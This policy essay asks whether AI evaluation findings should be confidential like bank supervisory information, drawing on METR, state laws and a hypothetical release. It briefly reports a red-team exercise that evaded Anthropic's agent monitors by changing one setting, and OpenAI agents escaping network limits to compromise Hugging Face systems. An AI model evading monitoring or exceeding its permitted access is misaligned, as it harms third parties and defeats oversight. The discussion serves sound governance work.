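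New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. Apart from anything the Act itself keeps secret, New York's general records law exempts from disclosure trade secrets and commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. This injury test resembles the one the Supreme Court rejected for federal records in *Argus Leader*.

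### Contracts with independent evaluators

Independent evaluators have no official secrecy rules to follow, but many sign contracts with the developers whose models they test. METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI had given it sensitive information, and METR said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication, which was not true of the other reports on METR's website.

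A developer has good reason to check a draft for trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. A right to approve the whole report also lets the developer delay or veto a conclusion it dislikes. Readers never see the reports it blocks, and they can't tell from a published report whether the developer used that right. Through its disclosure, METR at least alerted readers to that possibility.

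Even an evaluator with no such clause has reason to be careful, because it needs early access to the next model and the developer can give that access to someone else. Evaluators who test a public model through an ordinary account don't depend on the developer in this way and can publish without asking, but they see less. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) warns that developers' terms of use can also deter them, since a company may suspend the account of anyone who probes its safeguards.

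Evaluators also learn things from a developer's staff, and this became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

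The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

These accounts do not establish what information changed hands or whether OpenAI's agreement with METR covered it, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Whoever is right, the dispute could affect evaluations, because an employee who is unsure which conversations are allowed will probably tell an evaluator less, even if the contract permits more. California's protections for AI whistleblowers may not help, because SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and does not mention independent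 evaluators.

### Who can publish and who can block

| Finding | Who holds it | Who may publish | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's unclassified result on an unreleased model | CAISI, and the developer if CAISI shares it | CAISI or the developer, within the terms of their agreement | The White House can stop CAISI; the developer can enforce the agreement or sue to protect information it supplied |
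| Classified assessment of a model's cyber capabilities | The NSA and other agencies, and any cleared staff they share it with | Nobody, unless the government declassifies it | The government |
| AISI's result on a model lent by its developer | AISI, and the developer if AISI shares it | AISI or the developer, within the terms of access | Ministers; the developer, for information it supplied in confidence |
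| Model Report under the EU Code of Practice | The developer and the AI Office | The developer, which may have to publish a summary | The developer can redact its summary; Article 78 restricts the AI Office |
| California incident report or internal-use risk summary | The developer and the Office of Emergency Services | The developer; the state publishes anonymised incident summaries | The state can refuse records requests |
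| Independent evaluator's result under a contract | The evaluator, and usually the developer | Whoever the contract allows | The developer, if it has a right of approval |
| Independent evaluator's result on a public model | The evaluator | The evaluator | Nobody in advance, though the developer can suspend the evaluator's account |

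## Should AI evaluation findings have the same status?

If AI evaluation findings had the status of CSI, a developer could read an evaluator's conclusions about its model but could not disclose them without permission. The public would learn of them only if the agency in charge chose to publish them. Several writers want governments to supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks, but few discuss whether the findings should be confidential. Those who come closest to discussing it want more published than banking allows.

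### Who has argued for what

Wills makes the main case for bank-style supervision in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. He proposes a law forbidding developers to train models using more than a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills warns that supervisors might defer too much to the industry, and that hackers might target the information supervisors collect. He does not say who could disclose the supervisors' findings.

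Kevin Werbach's newsletter, *The Road to Accountable AI*, lists a series by him and Peter Conti-Brown on what AI policy can learn from bank supervision, including what Conti-Brown calls "anti-lessons." In a guest post, *Strategies for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Conti-Brown, Werbach and Coglianese (2025) describe the extreme variety of AI tools, uses and harms as the fundamental difficulty in regulating them. This variety is a reason to doubt that one confidentiality rule could suit every finding. Bank examiners study companies in broadly the same business, while an AI evaluator may test a coding agent one month and a model's knowledge of biology the next.

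Other proposals would give outsiders access like a bank examiner's without the same secrecy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites banking as a precedent for having independent evaluators work inside developers' offices with access like an employee's. But it also calls for those evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers record every important decision about a model. A supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would read a summary.

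Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, study proposals to license private bodies to test AI systems. They say that disputes over publishing findings already threaten evaluators' independence.

CSI has come up in AI policy mainly where banks are involved. Shah's proposal to protect regulators' AI briefings with the bank examination privilege covers only what officials tell banks and other companies they summon. In an October 2025 comment on banks' own use of AI, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked the White House science office to let banks share supervisory information with service providers. Neither proposal would forbid a developer from discussing an evaluation of its own model. The arguments for and against such a rule are therefore mostly inferences from banking, and nobody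 has tested them on AI.

### Candour

Evaluators who work inside a company depend on its staff, much as bank examiners do. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR said some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In one case, the monitoring covered only traffic with a certain label, and changing one setting avoided it. Charnock and colleagues expect staff to know about undocumented gaps. They warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere when an evaluator is present.

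The argument that confidentiality encourages candour applies to interviews and internal meetings, but much less to tests of the model itself. If an evaluator tries 200 times to get past a model's safeguards and succeeds 30 times, the result does not depend on how frank anyone was. A developer could distort it by providing a weaker version of the model or allowing too little time, but confidentiality would not prevent that.

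Some evidence also suggests that developers will cooperate without secrecy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR nonpublic information for a 2026 report on AI risks, and let METR publish the report without their approval. These four companies volunteered, so they may not be typical, and METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission. Still, their cooperation suggests that a rule could protect what individual employees say and leave the evaluator free to publish its conclusions. American courts make a similar distinction when they protect examiners' opinions but not the facts in an examination report.

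Publication might also make evaluators less blunt. But an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test the next model has a reason to soften its findings even if they stay secret.

### Runs

Unlike a bank's depositors, an AI developer's customers have no reason to rush to leave when they read about a model's weak safeguards. They can switch to a rival next month as easily as today, and those who stay do not lose money because others have left. The developer may still lose sales, just as a carmaker does after a bad crash test.

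The argument that confidentiality prevents runs mostly does not apply to AI developers, because shareholders cannot demand their money back overnight as depositors can. A bad finding could still alarm investors and make it harder to raise money, and a company with large spending commitments might then struggle. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. But without the threat of a run, this risk is a weak reason to hide a safety problem.

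### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Evaluators with deep access will see information that competitors would want, such as training methods. They may also see customers' conversations with a model, which need protection for the same reason as borrowers' details in an examination report. Contracts and existing law already protect much of this information, and redaction can protect most of the rest.

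The difficulty is deciding what a developer may redact. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" would need a narrow definition, because a failed safety test could be the most commercially sensitive finding in the report.

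The better argument for secrecy is that some findings are dangerous to publish. As Shah recounts in Notice & Comment, Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview turned up thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Publishing a list of them would have helped criminals. Instead, Anthropic gave selected companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supervised access to the model so that they could find and repair such flaws.

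Few bank examination findings would help an attacker, as some AI evaluation findings could. A leaked CAMELS rating may frighten depositors, but it does not show anyone how to steal from the bank. The closest parallel is a penetration test report, which banks already want examiners to read without taking a copy.

A CSI rule would keep dangerous details from attackers, but it could also keep those details from people who need them. An attack that works on one developer's safeguards may work on another's, so competitors need to hear about it quickly. If developers couldn't share findings, just as the Federal Reserve doesn't let banks compare examiners' feedback, other models could be left exposed to an attack that someone already knew how to stop.

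The danger also lies mostly in a report's details rather than its conclusion. An attacker who reads that the safeguards failed learns that an attack is worth trying, which a determined attacker would probably have assumed. So this argument supports restricting part of a report, whereas CSI rules keep the examiner's whole opinion confidential.

### The case for telling the public

A dangerous model can harm people who have never used it. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around limits on their network access and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a report by a UN scientific panel, say that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until July. If an evaluator had found the weakness in May and published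 a warning, other companies could have strengthened their defences.

A defender of secrecy could reply that most people can do little with such a warning, and that a supervisor who could stop the developer would protect them better. That is a good reply where such a supervisor exists, but CAISI, the American testing centre, does not regulate developers, and Britain's AI Security Institute cannot block a model. Until evaluators or regulators have that power, pressure from customers and the public is one of the few things that can make a developer fix a problem it would rather ignore.

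Deposit insurance makes secrecy easier to accept in banking. If examiners miss a problem and the bank fails, the FDIC repays insured depositors, so they lose little by not seeing the examiners' findings. Nobody automatically compensates the victims if an AI evaluator is wrong. Governments could make developers pay into a similar fund, which might cover the cost of a cyberattack but would do little for the victims of an epidemic.

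Other researchers also need to check the results. Kalkar and colleagues describe evaluation methods as still maturing, and a result can depend on how skilfully the evaluator questioned the model. Developers' policies do not guarantee such checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 90% for sharing evaluation results but 50% for replication, because Anthropic promised to release key materials without requiring anyone else to repeat the tests.

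Replication may require details that are too dangerous to publish, but a second evaluator could repeat those tests in private. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also suggests that evaluators publish a hash of a confidential test plan, which is a short code computed from the document that changes if anyone alters it. The evaluator could show the plan to a reviewer years later, and the reviewer could use the hash to confirm that it was the original.

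A bank accepts confidentiality rules because it cannot operate without a regulator. Where testing is voluntary, an AI developer might decline it if taking part meant losing the right to talk about its own product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which models a company uses internally, so they might not even know what they had missed.

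But developers may be more willing to host evaluators who publish nothing, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. The best answer to this drawback of openness is to make evaluation compulsory. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. California's new law on verification bodies lets the state approve evaluators but does not require developers to use them.

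Finally, secrecy can hide poor supervision. Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, said in *Evolving Bank Supervision* (2024) that confidentiality had kept most changes in bank supervision out of public view. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts that supervisors sometimes have little accountability but says they often work effectively anyway. Legislators and inspectors general can read confidential files, which is a partial safeguard, but the most revealing reviews in banking have come after a bank failed. Much of the expertise needed to spot a bad AI evaluation is outside government, among researchers who would not be allowed to see confidential findings.

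### Stopping developers from advertising good results

One argument for barring developers from disclosing evaluation findings is that they could otherwise publicize only the favorable ones. If a model did badly in one of five areas tested, its developer might announce that "government experts confirmed the model's safety in four key areas". Developers may also invite evaluators only when they expect a good result. Banking regulators prevent this sort of advertising by forbidding a bank to say anything about its rating, good or bad.

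Banning developers from disclosing findings would work, but it is stricter than necessary and would also stop a developer from admitting a bad result. The rule could instead require anyone who cites a finding to publish the evaluator's whole summary alongside it and to name the model version and test date. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator tested, so a developer should not be able to advertise last year's result for this year's model.

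Barring well-rated banks from disclosing their ratings also keeps customers from inferring that the banks that stay silent have bad ones. In AI, that inference would be useful. If three developers publish their results and a fourth refuses, customers will ask why, and the fourth will have a reason to improve its safeguards or at least explain its refusal.

### Writing the rule

Anyone drafting a confidentiality rule for AI findings would first have to decide what it covers. The Federal Reserve's rule covers anything "related to" its supervision, which has left banks unsure whether their own memos are included. An AI rule could cover only genuine trade secrets, personal data, the identities of employees who spoke in confidence, and details that would help someone cause serious harm or defeat a safeguard. It should leave out a developer's own test results, even if the evaluator has a copy.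 The rule could keep each draft report confidential for 30 days while the evaluator marks the passages that need protection under this definition.

A rule could place a duty of confidentiality on whoever holds the restricted details, without making the findings anyone's property. In banking, the claim that supervisory information is the regulator's property has become doubtful as a basis for prosecution, and a similar claim would make even less sense for a private evaluator's report. The evaluator should control the text of its report, while the developer keeps its rights in any secrets it supplied.

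AI evaluation findings should go to more recipients than supervisory information does in banking. The developer should get all the findings, including those withheld from the public, and the worst should reach its board. Charnock and colleagues suggest sending findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body if the problem remains, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. The evaluator should also be able to warn other developers with similar safeguards and let a second evaluator repeat the tests. Each of these recipients would sign a confidentiality agreement and, where possible, read the material on the developer's or evaluator's systems.

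Developers should be free to discuss their own models and dispute what an evaluator says, as long as they do not reveal restricted details. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists informing the public about evaluations as a task for which only developers can take primary responsibility, and a ban on discussing evaluations would prevent them from doing it. An American law that stopped a company from truthfully describing its own product could also be challenged under the First Amendment. A narrow ban on publishing instructions for an attack would be easier to defend.

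What the evaluator must publish is probably the most important choice. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They recommend the last, but note that some agreements might include an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings and leave only the bare statement. A mandatory rule should not allow that. At a minimum, a summary should give:

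- the version of the model, the date, and how much access and time the evaluator had
- what the evaluator concluded, including any safeguard it defeated
- whether the developer has fixed the problem, and whether anyone has checked
- whether the redactions affect the conclusions

The last item matters because recent agreements have been loose. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a useful limit. A developer could keep a record's contents secret for a stated reason and period, but could never conceal that the record exists.

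Secrecy for AI evaluation findings should end much sooner than the 25 years the OCC proposes for its old records. Anthropic fixed one bug less than 24 hours after METR found it. Details of a repaired flaw could become public 90 days after the repair, and other restricted details after a year unless an independent panel extends the period and explains why. These limits should not apply to information about how to make a weapon, which stays dangerous long after the model is obsolete. A panel could review that material every few years.

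Confidentiality must not stop people from reporting wrongdoing. Employees of both the developer and the evaluator should be able to take restricted details to a government authority without fear of dismissal or a lawsuit. If the authority is suppressing a finding, they also need another place to report it, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee. Charnock and colleagues point out that it is hard to decide which information these protections should cover. A whistleblower should be able to show an investigator the instructions for an attack, but not post them online.

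Penalties should apply to withholding as well as leaking, or developers and evaluators will mark too much as confidential, as banks do. An AI rule could reserve criminal penalties for people who knowingly release dangerous details. Developers that obstruct or misrepresent a required summary could pay fines, and evaluators that suppress findings could lose their official approval. The OCC would define disclosure to include inaction that allows access, and AI developers need a similar provision because their own agents may be able to open internal files.

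### One finding under three rules

Marlow, a hypothetical developer, plans to release a model on 1 June. On 1 May a government evaluator finds that someone could defeat the model's safeguards against biological misuse. Marlow repairs the safeguards, and on 20 May the evaluator reports that they now stop most attacks but not all. Whitby, another hypothetical developer, already sells a model with similar safeguards and the same weakness. Nobody has the power to block Marlow's release.

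Under a full CSI rule, Marlow can share the finding only with its own staff and the contractors who need it for the repair. Under a publish-by-default rule, the evaluator must publish its report within 14 days unless it persuades a judge that a passage is too dangerous to publish. The tiered rule requires a public summary by the day of release, restricts the dangerous details, and sets a date for reviewing or releasing them.

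| Date | Full CSI rule | Publish by default | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 May | The evaluator and Marlow know | The evaluator and Marlow know | The evaluator and Marlow know; the evaluator warns Whitby in confidence |
| 15 May | Marlow's contractors also know | Anyone can read the report, including Whitby and potential attackers | A second evaluator is repeating the test |
| 1 June | Customers can buy the model but cannot learn of the finding | Customers know about the original weakness, and perhaps about the incomplete repair | Customers can read that the safeguards failed and that the repair is incomplete |
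| One year later | The finding is still confidential | The report is still public | A panel decides which details to release; any method of causing harm stays restricted |

The CSI rule fails if the evaluating agency makes a bad decision. The agency may disclose its own information, so it could warn Whitby or publish a statement, but nothing obliges it to. If it does neither, Marlow cannot lawfully warn Whitby, and Whitby's model remains open to the same attack. Marlow's customers do not know there is anything to ask about. They may not learn that officials knew about the weakness unless someone exploits it and an inspector general investigates.

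Publishing by default is better for customers but more dangerous for everyone if the evaluator makes a mistake. Suppose the evaluator removes the attack from the report but leaves in enough of the test record for an expert to reconstruct it. Marlow's model is not yet on sale, but Whitby's is, and Whitby learns of the problem at the same time as potential attackers, when nobody can take the report back. An evaluator that foresees this might avoid testing for the worst dangers, or avoid writing down what it finds.

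The tiered rule handles both problems better, but it could fail in less obvious ways. More people know the details, so a leak is more likely than under the CSI rule. The panel might release details of a repaired flaw that can still be exploited in old copies of a model. Publishing the summary on release day leaves customers no time to object before the release, so a deadline a week earlier would be better.

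The rule is most likely to fail by allowing a summary with almost no information. American bank regulators began filling their orders with boilerplate after Congress made the orders public, and Marlow will press for wording such as "the evaluation identified opportunities to strengthen certain safeguards". A customer could read that without realising that the safeguards had failed. The rule should therefore require the evaluator to state, yes or no, whether it defeated the safeguards and whether it could still do so on the day of release.
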